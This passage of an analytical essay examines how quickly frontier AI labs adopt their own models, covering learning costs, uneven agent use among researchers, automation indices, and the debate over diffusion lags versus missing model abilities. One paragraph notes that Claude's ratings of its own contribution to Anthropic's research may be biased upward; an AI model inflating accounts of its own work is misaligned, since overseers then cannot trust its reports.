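Here e is the skilled labour the plant assigns to learning, κ is the share of know-how it loses each period, and θ and ν set how productive learning is. Learning slows as μ approaches 1, because less potential remains. If the plant assigns nobody to learning, μ falls. Greenwood and Yorukoglu also assume that a new plant starts with a lower μ when machines are improving faster, since the new equipment is less familiar. Faster improvement therefore makes each adoption more expensive, even though the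 machines are better.

Evidence for learning includes a cotton mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, that added no new machinery between 1836 and 1856. Its output per hour of work still grew by 2.3% a year, or nearly 60% over the two decades. This is similar to holding an AI model fixed and measuring how its benefit grows. A workforce that changed its machines every few months could not have achieved most of that gain.

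*Can Technology Improvements Cause Productivity Slowdowns?* reaches a similar conclusion. When firms adopt new technologies faster, they commit more workers and equipment to technologies they have little experience with, so measured productivity growth falls for a time, as in the J-curve. Bessen (2003), in *Technology Adoption Costs and Productivity Growth*, estimated how much these adoption costs had depressed official productivity growth in American manufacturing. The official rate fell from 1.52% a year between 1949 and 1973 to 1.13% between 1974 and 1988. Accounting for adoption costs raises the later rate to between 1.45% and 1.76%, which removes most or all of the slowdown.

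These results do not settle whether faster change must raise the cost for AI. Unlike a new loom, an AI model can help people learn to use it. Anthropic has added a command to Claude Code that trims outdated instructions from users' files, and 43% of the commits that Kim studied list an AI coding assistant as co-author.

### Constant relearning or less setup

Labs might never finish adapting to new models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that new models raise a lab's potential output by an average of 2 points a week, on a scale where its output was once 100, and staff close half of the remaining gap every six weeks. The gap then settles at about 17 points, which keeps the lab roughly nine weeks behind what its models would allow. Its output still rises by 2 points a week, because the gap stays the same size.

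The gap would be wider if staff lost expertise at each switch. More frequent releases need not make this loss worse if each one is a smaller change, because staff would lose less expertise each time. Fixed costs, however, rise with the number of releases. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing companies' AI systems, treats every prompt as a "behavioural specification" that a team must check again whenever the model changes. A lab that has to rerun all its checks for each release does twice as much checking if releases come twice as often, however small the changes are.

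In the other future, each model needs less setup than the last, so adoption becomes easier. The removal of resets, sprints and most of a system prompt is evidence for this. Practice at switching may also help, although Kim found little sign that developers learn to prepare. Projects that had been through one model retirement were just as likely to migrate late the next time (73%), but their median delay after the shutdown fell from 45 days to 22.

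Anthropic's engineer expects a mixture of the two, and writes that "the space of interesting harness combinations doesn't shrink as models improve". Once a model can build a simple application alone, people write a new harness to attempt a harder one. Setup for any given task could then become cheaper while a lab's total spending on harnesses stays the same or rises. That would be better than repeated relearning, since the lab would be paying for new abilities instead of recovering old ones.

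A lab could find out which description fits by testing each new model on the same research tasks with no custom harness, with the harness built for the previous model, and with a harness that staff have had six weeks to retune. If the retuned harness's lead over the other two shrinks with every release, setup is becoming less important. If the lead stays the same, the lab will have to keep retuning for each new model. The comparison should include harder tasks as models improve, because they would soon complete an easy set without a harness.

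## How unevenly do researchers inside AI labs use AI?

A shared harness saves a lab the most time when all its researchers use it, but people in the same lab rely on agents to very different degrees. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 a day of inference, the computing that runs a trained model. Researchers at the 90th percentile used over $7,000 a day, about twelve times as much. At that rate, each would use more than $1.75 million of inference in 250 working days.

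### How OpenAI counted

OpenAI valued this use at the API prices customers pay, so the sums measure usage rather than the company's own spending. It counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The figures cover most, but not all, of the agent use.

Two percentiles don't determine the full distribution. If spending were lognormal, the lopsided shape that incomes often have, the top tenth of researchers would account for about three-quarters of the total, and the average would be around $3,800, more than six times the median. OpenAI's total use could then grow several times over while most of its researchers worked much as before.

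To get its figure of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in mid-August, OpenAI added up how long its agents ran. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, converts this to 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day, which is possible because several agents can run at once. Like the spending figures, this average could hide large differences. A hundred researchers would reach it if ten of them each ran 140 hours of agents a day, or about six agents around the clock, and the other ninety ran 12 hours each. (These numbers are invented.)

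The 3.1 workdays measure how long agents ran, although Kahn described them as "research output". Agents may spend some of that time repeating each other's work or pursuing an approach that the researcher later abandons. Running time may also include waiting. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which measured how long OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran for the company's staff, counted pauses of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses as active time.

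Their figures show a similar spread across the whole company. On 11 June 2026, the median employee who used Codex ran it for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran it for about 71 hours a day.

Spending is also a poor measure of output. A more expensive model raises the bill for the same task, and a researcher whose agent fails five times pays more than one whose agent succeeds at once. Tunguz, an investor, reads OpenAI's chart as showing that the median researcher used only $14 a day in late March. Willison (2026) notes that the median levelled off around $150 in early summer, then climbed steeply from late July. He guesses that staff had just got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, part of the rise came from a new model rather than from new habits. But OpenAI was restricting work on Astra in August, while the median was still rising, so access to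 Astra probably wasn't the whole cause.

### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) examined the same question a year earlier, when Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were the company's best models. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts. On average, respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive.

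More than half of respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. This was the lowest of five answer bands, so it could mean a fifth of someone's work or none of it. Respondents may also have differed on whether "fully delegate" allows light checking.

Anthropic calls 14% of respondents "power users" because they reported gains of more than 100%. If the average gain was 50%, the other 86% gained at most about 42% on average. Even if the others had gained nothing, the power users would have averaged only about 4.6 times their old output. Differences in reported output at Anthropic were therefore probably much smaller than the twelvefold difference in spending at OpenAI, though the two labs measured different things a year apart.

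Some people at Anthropic spent more time on tasks when they used Claude. They usually said they had to debug and clean up its code, or work harder to understand code they hadn't written. A few spent longer because Claude helped them persist with problems they would once have given up on.

The survey probably missed some of the lightest users. About half the responses came from posts in the company's Slack channels, and the rest from direct messages to 207 people, of whom 31% replied. Staff with strong opinions about Claude were more likely to answer. Because the survey was not anonymous, respondents may also have exaggerated Claude's benefits.

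Uneven AI use makes small surveys unreliable. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers mainly on a survey of 16 staff. If 14% of staff are power users, a random sample of 16 will include none of them about 9% of the time, and four or more about 18% of the time. The answers from two such samples could differ a lot even though the model is the same.

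### Which parts of research people give to agents

To see what its researchers used agents for, OpenAI sorted the tokens their agents produced with a list of research tasks from Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026). The list takes its name from a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, and it divides the work of a frontier lab into six phases:

| Phase | What it includes |
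|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, other groups' work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions |

Agent use grew in every phase between January and August 2026. High-level planning, which belongs to the deciding phase, remained a minimal share of tokens, partly because it needs few words. In a hypothetical example, an agent writes a 500-token recommendation on which experiment to run, then 49,500 tokens of code and logs to run it. Planning is half of the tasks but 1% of the tokens. The small share doesn't prove that agents have little influence on plans, although OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities.

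Anthropic uses Epoch AI's scale to measure how much of each task AI does, instead of counting tokens. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that by August 2026, Claude was doing at least large chunks of the task, under close human direction, in more than 90% of the company's AI research and development, but was not fully autonomous in any of it. The index doesn't measure how much each researcher uses AI, so a few heavy users could account for much of the 90%.

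The 2025 interviews suggest why planning lagged. Anthropic's staff kept high-level thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that depended on "taste" or on knowing the organisation. Many described the boundary between what they kept and what they delegated as a "moving target". Between February and August 2025, the share of Claude Code sessions that involved designing or planning code rose from 1% to 10%, though planning code is a narrower task than choosing a research direction.

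### Why some researchers use so much more

Kahn says the gap at OpenAI exists because a few people are comfortable running many agents, while most use them "sparingly and hesitantly". If that is the main reason, the gap is largely an adoption lag, and training could close it. OpenAI hasn't published the data needed to check this, such as spending by people who do the same job, and several other explanations are plausible.

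The most likely explanation for uneven use is that researchers do different work. Someone who tests hundreds of settings for a training run can give each test to an agent, while someone who manages three projects has much less to hand over, and OpenAI counts both as researchers. At Anthropic in 2025, 55% of the pre-training team's Claude Code use was for building new features, much of which meant running extra experiments. The security team used it most often to understand existing code (49%). People also preferred to delegate work that they could check easily, that bored them, or whose quality didn't matter much. One engineer tended not to give Claude tasks that seemed exciting.

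Johnston and colleagues found that OpenAI staff without management duties devoted a larger share of their Codex use to engineering operations, while managers and executives devoted a larger share to working with colleagues. These shares don't show whether managers and executives use Codex more or less than other staff overall.

Usage limits probably explain little of the gap at OpenAI, because the company set none for its staff, at least as of June. Computing power for experiments may matter more. Agents need GPUs to run the experiments they write, so a researcher with a larger GPU allocation can keep more agents running. Two equally skilled researchers could therefore have very different AI bills.

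Security rules may also have affected the August figures, which OpenAI collected during its restrictions on Astra. People on the most sensitive projects had to rebuild their workflows, which may have reduced their use of agents, or increased it if agents did the rebuilding. The median kept rising, so the rules did not stop the typical researcher from using agents more.

More data from other labs would help to separate these causes. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that information on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and that these releases are patchy. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures may not hold at Google DeepMind or Meta, where projects, tools and rules on tool use may differ.

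### When a team moves at the pace of one member

How much an uneven distribution matters depends on how people's work fits together. Take a team of four, in which each person handles one stage of every change to a model. Without AI, each stage takes four hours, so each person can handle ten changes in a 40-hour week. The team then starts using agents, with different results for each member. (All the numbers are invented.)

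| Stage | Speedup with AI | Changes this person can handle per week |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the experiment | 5x | 50 |
| Preparing the infrastructure | 3x | 30 |
| Building the evaluation | 2x | 20 |
| Reviewing code and results | 1.1x | 11 |

The average speedup is about 2.8x, but the team finishes only 11 changes a week because every change has to pass the reviewer. The team would still finish 11 if its fastest member became twice as fast again, but it would finish 20 if the reviewer reached a 2x speedup.

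The team could also divide the work differently. If everyone could do every stage at the speeds in the table, each change would take about 7.8 hours of work in total, and the four people would finish nearly 21 changes a week, 2.1 times as many as before. But some of the others may not know enough to review the results, and nobody should review their own code.

The average is the right measure when the four people work on independent projects. A team looking for one good idea may move at the pace of its fastest member, if everyone can use the idea once somebody finds it. One Anthropic researcher described running many copies of Claude at once, each exploring a different approach to a problem. A few people working this way could speed up a whole lab's search for ideas even if their colleagues hardly used agents.

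A team's slowest essential member may be slow because of the work itself, not reluctance to use AI. A senior researcher's job, for example, may consist of judging which results to believe, and agents may save little time on that. Getting this person to use more agents would then help the team less than sending them fewer, better-prepared decisions.

### How heavy users' methods spread

Heavy users' methods spread more easily when people can write them down. Codex users can save a workflow as a "skill", a reusable package of instructions that may also include software and connections to other tools, and share it with colleagues. According to Johnston and colleagues, 96% of OpenAI's active Codex users used at least one skill during one week in June 2026, though some of these skills came with the product rather than from a colleague.

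OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters show how quickly a group can catch up. In January 2026, they hardly used Codex, while engineers were already doing most of their AI work in it. In early April, Codex produced about 20% of the lawyers' and recruiters' AI output, and within a month it produced about 75%. During this period the company ran training sessions and regularly collected feedback. Johnston and colleagues don't separate the effect of that training from that of better models and new features. The share also doesn't measure how well people used Codex.

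Researchers at OpenAI switched to agents later than its engineers did, but their AI use then grew faster. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June 2026, the median person in research was producing 56 times as much text with AI as in November 2025. In engineering, the increase was 27-fold.

Between 7 April and 11 June, typical users at OpenAI narrowed the relative gap with the heaviest users. Daily running time rose by 88% at the 99th percentile of employees and by a larger percentage lower down the distribution, though the heaviest users still added the most hours.

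Methods that depend on knowing a particular codebase are harder to pass on. One Anthropic employee called the "cold start problem" the biggest obstacle to delegating work to Claude, which lacked the employee's accumulated knowledge of the team's code. Writing that knowledge down would help the whole team, but the employee found it quicker to do the task alone. A lab can change that by giving heavy users time to write and maintain skills for others.

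People also learn by asking each other questions, which they may do less often when they use agents. One Anthropic employee said that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude, and a senior engineer noticed that junior colleagues came to them less often. About half of those interviewed saw no change in how their teams worked together. Where people do ask each other less, a junior researcher may get a quicker answer from Claude but miss the chance to see how an experienced colleague uses it.

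## Do frontier labs adopt their own models faster than ordinary firms?

Even if a lab's researchers use agents unevenly, the typical one uses far more AI than most programmers elsewhere. The median OpenAI researcher used $600 of AI a day in mid-August 2026, or about $12,600 over a month of 21 working days. The software company that set out to double its output, and put no limit on AI spending, spent $856 per developer on Claude Code in April. The OpenAI figure is about fifteen times as high, but it is four months newer and values use at list prices.

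Heavy use of AI at frontier labs doesn't prove that they adopt it faster than ordinary firms, because their staff may have had more time with the models or may have more work that suits agents.

### Why a lab might be quick

A lab's staff can use a model before anyone else. In October 2026, Anthropic staff with the company's best internal model claimed twice the productivity gain that staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. No customer had the newer model. One of the unreleased models METR examined had finished training in July and was still unavailable to customers in early November, more than three months later.

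This head start also affects how fast progress looks from outside. METR estimated Anthropic's acceleration at 1.9x, compared with 1.7x in the company's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

However, getting a model earlier does not shorten the adoption lag. If a lab gets a model in July, a bank gets it in November, and each needs a year to get the full benefit, both have a one-year lag.

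Other advantages could shorten the lag itself. Staff at a lab can change their own tools and report an agent's failures to the people who train the next model, while a customer has to work around them. Nearly everything an AI researcher produces is also a file that an agent can read, edit and test. A manufacturer that wants agents to manage its stock has to connect them to warehouses and suppliers.

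Labs can also afford more computing power. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), about 20% of respondents reported that operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI, whereas OpenAI's staff had no usage limits as of June.

Few outsiders have a say in how a lab uses a model internally. ETV Bharat notes that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. By contrast, a hospital that wants an agent to adjust drug doses must first satisfy regulators and insurers.

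Competition pushes labs in the same direction. A statement on pacing AI development, which Anthropic co-founder Clark reprints, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

### What holds a lab back

Labs keep their best methods secret. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted the report to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded to the report, defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speedup risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Researchers could copy AlexNet within a year because its code was public, but a lab that wants to copy a rival's way of working with agents has to rediscover it. Secrecy may also slow adoption inside a lab, if a team can't share a harness because it reveals too much about a confidential project.

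Security controls can take away access that staff already had, as they did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

Labs have a lot of computing power, but their customers want it too. If a lab has spare chips, running another internal agent costs it little more than electricity. If customers would buy all its capacity, each hour of internal use costs the lab what a customer would have paid for that hour. So a lab's own AI use gets more expensive as its products become more popular.

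Large training runs give labs a reason to be cautious. As an invented example, suppose an agent's change to the training code saves three days of a researcher's time but has a 1 in 500 chance of ruining a run that would take the equivalent of 2,000 days of work to repeat. The expected loss is four days, so the lab should not accept the change without further checks. The same chance of an error on an internal website would hardly matter. By McCandlish's summary, METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

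### Claude's share of the code

Before the Claude Code preview launched in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. Anthropic counts only lines merged into production. Its leaders have given a higher estimate, 90% or more, that includes scripts and experimental code. The company considers its 80% figure conservative because it can't trace all of Claude's code and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools instead of people.

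The percentage of code written by an agent can be high even if engineers have handed over none of their old work. If a company's output of code per engineer rises eightfold, as Anthropic's did between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and an agent writes all of the extra code, the agent's share is 87.5%, even if people write as much as before. Some Anthropic staff have stopped writing code, including one who had written none for about five months. But most of Claude's code must be additional, because engineers produced so much less code in total in 2024.

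A company that needs no more software than before could reach 80% only by delegating four-fifths of its existing programming. Labs can raise the figure more easily because they have many experiments to run and tools to build.

### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers more of the research process than code does. It rates work on Epoch AI's six-level scale.

| Level | AI's role | What it means |
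|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasionally handy for lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
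| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Mint reports that Anthropic built the index by examining records of its own work, including Slack messages and other documents. Claude then did much of the rating. The share of work at level 4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

Using work records has an advantage over asking people how much AI helps them. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its coarse questions, its framing and its small sample. But an agent logs everything it does, while two researchers who settle a question over lunch may leave no trace, so the records could make Claude's contribution look larger than it was.

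Claude's ratings of its own contribution may also be biased. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Epoch AI calls its scale "quite subjective" even when people do the rating.

The index can also make gradual change look sudden. Suppose every task in a lab moved from 3.4 to 3.6 and the rater rounded to the nearest level. The measured share of work that AI leads would jump from 0% to 100%. Anthropic's rise from under 1% to 26% may therefore include many tasks that were already close to level 4 in February.

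Anthropic has urged other developers to publish similar figures with a public method, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. Comparable figures would help show whether Anthropic is typical of frontier labs.

### Adoption in ordinary firms

According to the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, about 18% of American firms used AI in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. Large companies are further ahead. Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among those at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents, meaning it had moved beyond pilots in at least one part of the business. The share a year earlier was 27%. At smaller organisations, it stayed at 22%.

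| Measure | Earlier | Later | Average change per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) | About 5 points |
| Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | About 4 points |
| American firms using AI | About 18% (November 2025) | About 22% (July 2026) | About 0.5 points |
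| Large organisations scaling agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) | About 1 point |

The Anthropic figures rose four to ten times as fast as the others, but that ratio doesn't measure how much faster Anthropic adopts AI. The Anthropic rows measure how much of one company's work AI does. The other rows count organisations that pass a threshold of AI use, so a firm where AI drafts a few emails can count the same as one where agents write most of the software. Anthropic would have scored 100% on the Census measure throughout and shown no growth.

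The McKinsey figures also depend on who answered. Of the respondents who used AI in their own jobs, 654 were top executives and 195 were employees without management duties. Executives know whether the company has launched an agent programme, but may not know how much work the agents do.

A fairer comparison is between labs and other people who write software. GitHub received about one billion commits in 2025, or roughly 19 million a week. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, about 14 times as many, according to Anthropic. Agents make many small commits, and some commits come from new users or AI companies, so this doesn't mean that each programmer became 14 times as productive. But it suggests that coding agents spread very quickly outside the labs too. In McKinsey's survey, 31% of respondents at large organisations reported scaling coding agents. Part of the adoption gap between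 Anthropic and the average firm therefore comes from how much of their work is programming.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the capital share of AI research spending, the part that goes to assets such as computing rather than to staff. A bank could calculate the same figure for its software department, so the two could be compared directly.

Most companies have not yet gained financially from wide adoption of AI. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to it, about the same as in 2025. At Anthropic, too, individual gains look much larger than the collective gain. Staff estimated theirs at 12x, but METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered quick Slack polls with little thought, Infobae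 reports. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI, which, taken literally, means AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7x. Anthropic's progress and other companies' earnings are different outcomes, but by METR's estimate Anthropic is already benefiting measurably as an organisation.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

In "AI as Normal Technology", the best-known case for slow change, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In their newsletter of the same name, they restate the core of the argument, that a long chain of causes separates a more capable model from its effects on society, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it. They think this would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because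 many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems.

Companies turn new methods into products, which people then adopt and adapt to. In slides hosted by the World Bank, Narayanan describes speed limits at every stage, including how quickly people can adopt technology. According to the slides, about 40% of American adults use generative AI, but it is used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Those gains are a quarter of the share of hours, which implies that AI saves about a quarter of the time in which people use it.

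This premise is much weaker inside a lab. In August 2025, Anthropic's staff estimated Claude's share of their work at 59%. Even if that estimate was three times too high, they were using Claude for a far larger share of their time than the average worker, and so got much more practice.

Organisations also have to change before they can benefit from AI, and Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as his example. This applies to labs almost as much as to other companies. At Anthropic, code review is a bottleneck, and staff also now produce far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue. Among ordinary companies, those that McKinsey classes as "high performers", about 6% of respondents, redesign their workflows instead of adding AI to existing ones. A lab may be able to reorganise faster than a large manufacturer, but it still has to reorganise.

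Adopting AI sometimes requires changes to laws, institutions and social norms. These requirements do little to slow a lab's internal use of AI as long as few outsiders regulate it, although a lab can impose limits on itself.

Development and deployment also overlap in a frontier lab. When Anthropic's researchers use an unreleased model to build its successor, they are deploying it months before any customer can. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deployment as the stage where governments and institutions have the most chance to shape the effects of AI, but that chance is smaller when they cannot see the first deployment.

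The wider economy would not necessarily change as quickly as a lab. Anthropic, which expects much faster progress than Narayanan and Kapoor do, agrees that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Even if a lab sped up its research, hospitals and factories could take years to use the results.

The two views conflict over whether AI can keep improving without being widely used. Narayanan argues that models have already learned what they can from the internet and now have to learn by doing, so slow adoption will slow invention too. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that artificial general intelligence "can't be developed in an ivory tower".

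A lab can let an agent practice much of programming in-house. The agent can fail at a coding task thousands of times in a sandbox without hurting anyone, and tests show when it has succeeded. By contrast, a self-driving car has to drive in real traffic, and an agent that advises a sales team has to wait for customers to respond.

Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which a lab can practise on, so the result may not carry over to messier work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4x when METR included models from other labs. If the acceleration extends to work without clear answers, while few people outside the labs use the newest models for it, Narayanan's premise will be in doubt. If it doesn't, labs may need their customers'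 experience, in which case slow adoption elsewhere would hold back their own research.

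## Is the shortfall a delay, or are the models missing abilities?

When a lab gets less from a model than its test results suggest, the staff may still be adapting to it, or the model may be unable to do the work. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have argued about this publicly. They mostly discuss diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy, but the same disagreement applies inside a lab.

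### Patel's argument from new hires

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) wrote, "Economic diffusion lag is cope for missing capabilities." "Cope" is slang for a comforting excuse.

Patel argues that companies would adopt capable models quickly, since they hire strangers all the time and skilled immigrants find useful work almost at once. An AI model with a skilled worker's abilities should be even easier to take on, because it could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes and copies of it could share what they learned. Hiring the wrong person is costly, but a company that had vetted one copy could safely start a thousand more. If models were that capable, companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on them. They spend far less, so he concludes that the models "just lack the capabilities necessary for broad economic value".

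Patel thinks the models mainly lack the ability to learn on the job. He describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel replies that it would not be worth building one training process for the way her lab prepares its slides and another for the lab's next small task, when a person can learn each task from a few corrections.

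The weakest step in Patel's argument is the comparison with new hires, because they also take time to become useful. Companies already have contracts, managers and access rules for people, so they can hire faster than if they had to create these first. Patel could answer that a capable enough agent would fit into the same arrangements, as a remote employee does.

He also excludes coding from his claim that AI provides little value, so in a lab his argument applies mainly to the other parts of research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results.

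### Amodei's reply

In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei agreed that important abilities are missing, saying, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI" (artificial general intelligence). But he thinks diffusion also takes time in its own right. He sees "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast" at Anthropic and among its customers.

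Amodei's main example is Claude Code, which a developer can set up easily. Start-ups adopt it many months before a large food company does. There, lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and executives have to justify the cost and plan how to introduce it to perhaps 3,000 developers. Both companies can buy the same model on the same day, so a missing ability can't by itself explain why one starts later. But the food company may also have less work that suits the agent, and so less reason to hurry. Amodei sells the product and has an interest in blaming customers' procedures rather than the product's limits.

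A lab does not have to buy its own model, so it skips most of these steps. Two of Amodei's other examples do apply to labs, which still have to change an agent's security permissions and rewrite the old software that checks code before release.

Amodei also doubts that on-the-job learning matters much for coding. Customers rarely complain that Claude Code is unfamiliar with their code, because it can read the code before it starts. Patel objected that few other jobs have a written memory as complete as a codebase. AI research falls somewhere in between, because an agent can read the code and the logs of past experiments, but not the reasons a senior researcher never wrote down.

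Patel then asked why, if coding models make researchers much more productive, the lab with the best one doesn't pull ahead. Amodei estimated that coding models gave a total speedup of about 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier, which had been too little to matter. His estimate is far below the individual gains Anthropic's staff reported that spring. He expected the speedup to grow as Anthropic removed the remaining bottlenecks.

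### Agents on unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do a whole research project. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for.

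For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs for experiments and web access. The original papers' authors helped set the budgets and then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering with human help on only one bug in the harness. They fixed crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' success fits other evidence that they do well when a task has a known right answer. Anthropic notes that AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 and had saturated it fifteen months later.

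The agents' judgement was much worse. Their first ideas resembled those of the original authors, but the agents abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent started over when its approach failed, even though both had more than half of their model budget left at the end.

Kirgis and colleagues had already tried some of the fixes a lab would try. They told the agents to explore for longer after pilot runs, and gave them AI reviewers. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. A second agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, attempted one of the questions with a program that restarted it whenever it stopped early. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days and also failed to make a novel contribution. These changes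 affected how the agents used their budgets but did not improve their judgement, which supports Patel's view.

The study is small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company limits what Claude Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research. A lab could use a better model and spend longer on the harness. It could also have a researcher step in on the second day to say that the data were too narrow, a kind of scientific guidance that nobody gave these agents.

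### Evidence from OpenAI and Meta

Researchers at OpenAI stepped in during over half of the successful tasks equivalent to four to eight hours of human work. This could point to either a delay or a missing ability. If a researcher supplied a fact that nobody had written down, OpenAI had not finished setting the agent up, but if the researcher corrected a poor choice of experiment, the agent lacked judgement. Anthropic's data on interruptions of Claude Code don't separate the two explanations either, because the most common reason combines missing context with corrections. OpenAI also doesn't compare the agent with people, who may need as much help with similar tasks in their first months on the job.

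From January to July 2026, OpenAI's agents generally succeeded more often on tasks at several levels of difficulty. But Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the company's data show little progress on real research tasks. He puts the agents' 80% horizon, the length of task they complete four times out of five, at about 15 minutes and sees no growth in it through July.

Agents can become much more useful for long tasks even if their 80% horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, doesn't grow. To use invented numbers, their success rate on four-hour tasks might rise from 40% to 60% over a year while their success rate on 15-minute tasks stays at 80%.

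A flat horizon on real work would still contrast sharply with the rapid growth METR has measured on test tasks. Patel could say that the tests leave out abilities that real work requires. But as researchers come to trust agents, they may give them harder tasks, which would hide an improvement. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the data can't settle this. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the difference between tidy tasks and messy real-world ones among the four biggest open questions about when AGI will arrive.

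Meta reorganised partly because it expected more from AI agents. In May 2026, it laid off about 10% of its workforce and moved roughly 7,000 employees to AI-focused teams. On 2 July, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff that agent development over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", according to a Reuters report based on a recording (*Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*, Jerusalem Post).

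Zuckerberg blamed the agents' slow progress, which supports Patel's view. But he also said that executives had misjudged the timing of the reorganisation, and the new teams were only about two months old. Large layoffs and reassignments can disrupt a company however capable its agents are. He expected more significant benefits within three to six months, and these could come from better agents or from teams settling in.

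### Abilities that need a long setup

The two explanations are hard to separate because people disagree about how much setup an agent may need before they say it lacks an ability. Suppose an agent chooses poor datasets when a researcher gives it only a question, but chooses well after the team spends 12 weeks writing examples, checks and notes on past mistakes. Suppose also that a new colleague would have needed four weeks of similar help. By Patel's comparison with a new hire, the agent lacked the ability. Someone who stresses diffusion could say that the model already had the ability and the lab took 12 weeks to use it.

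If the setup an agent needs for a task is no greater than the help a new hire would need, both sides can call the wait a delay. If no amount of setup is enough, both can agree that the ability is missing. They disagree about tasks that an agent could do, but only with more setup than the help a new hire would need. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues can't show whether open-ended research is one of these tasks or whether no setup would be enough, because a failed run rules out only the setups that people tried.

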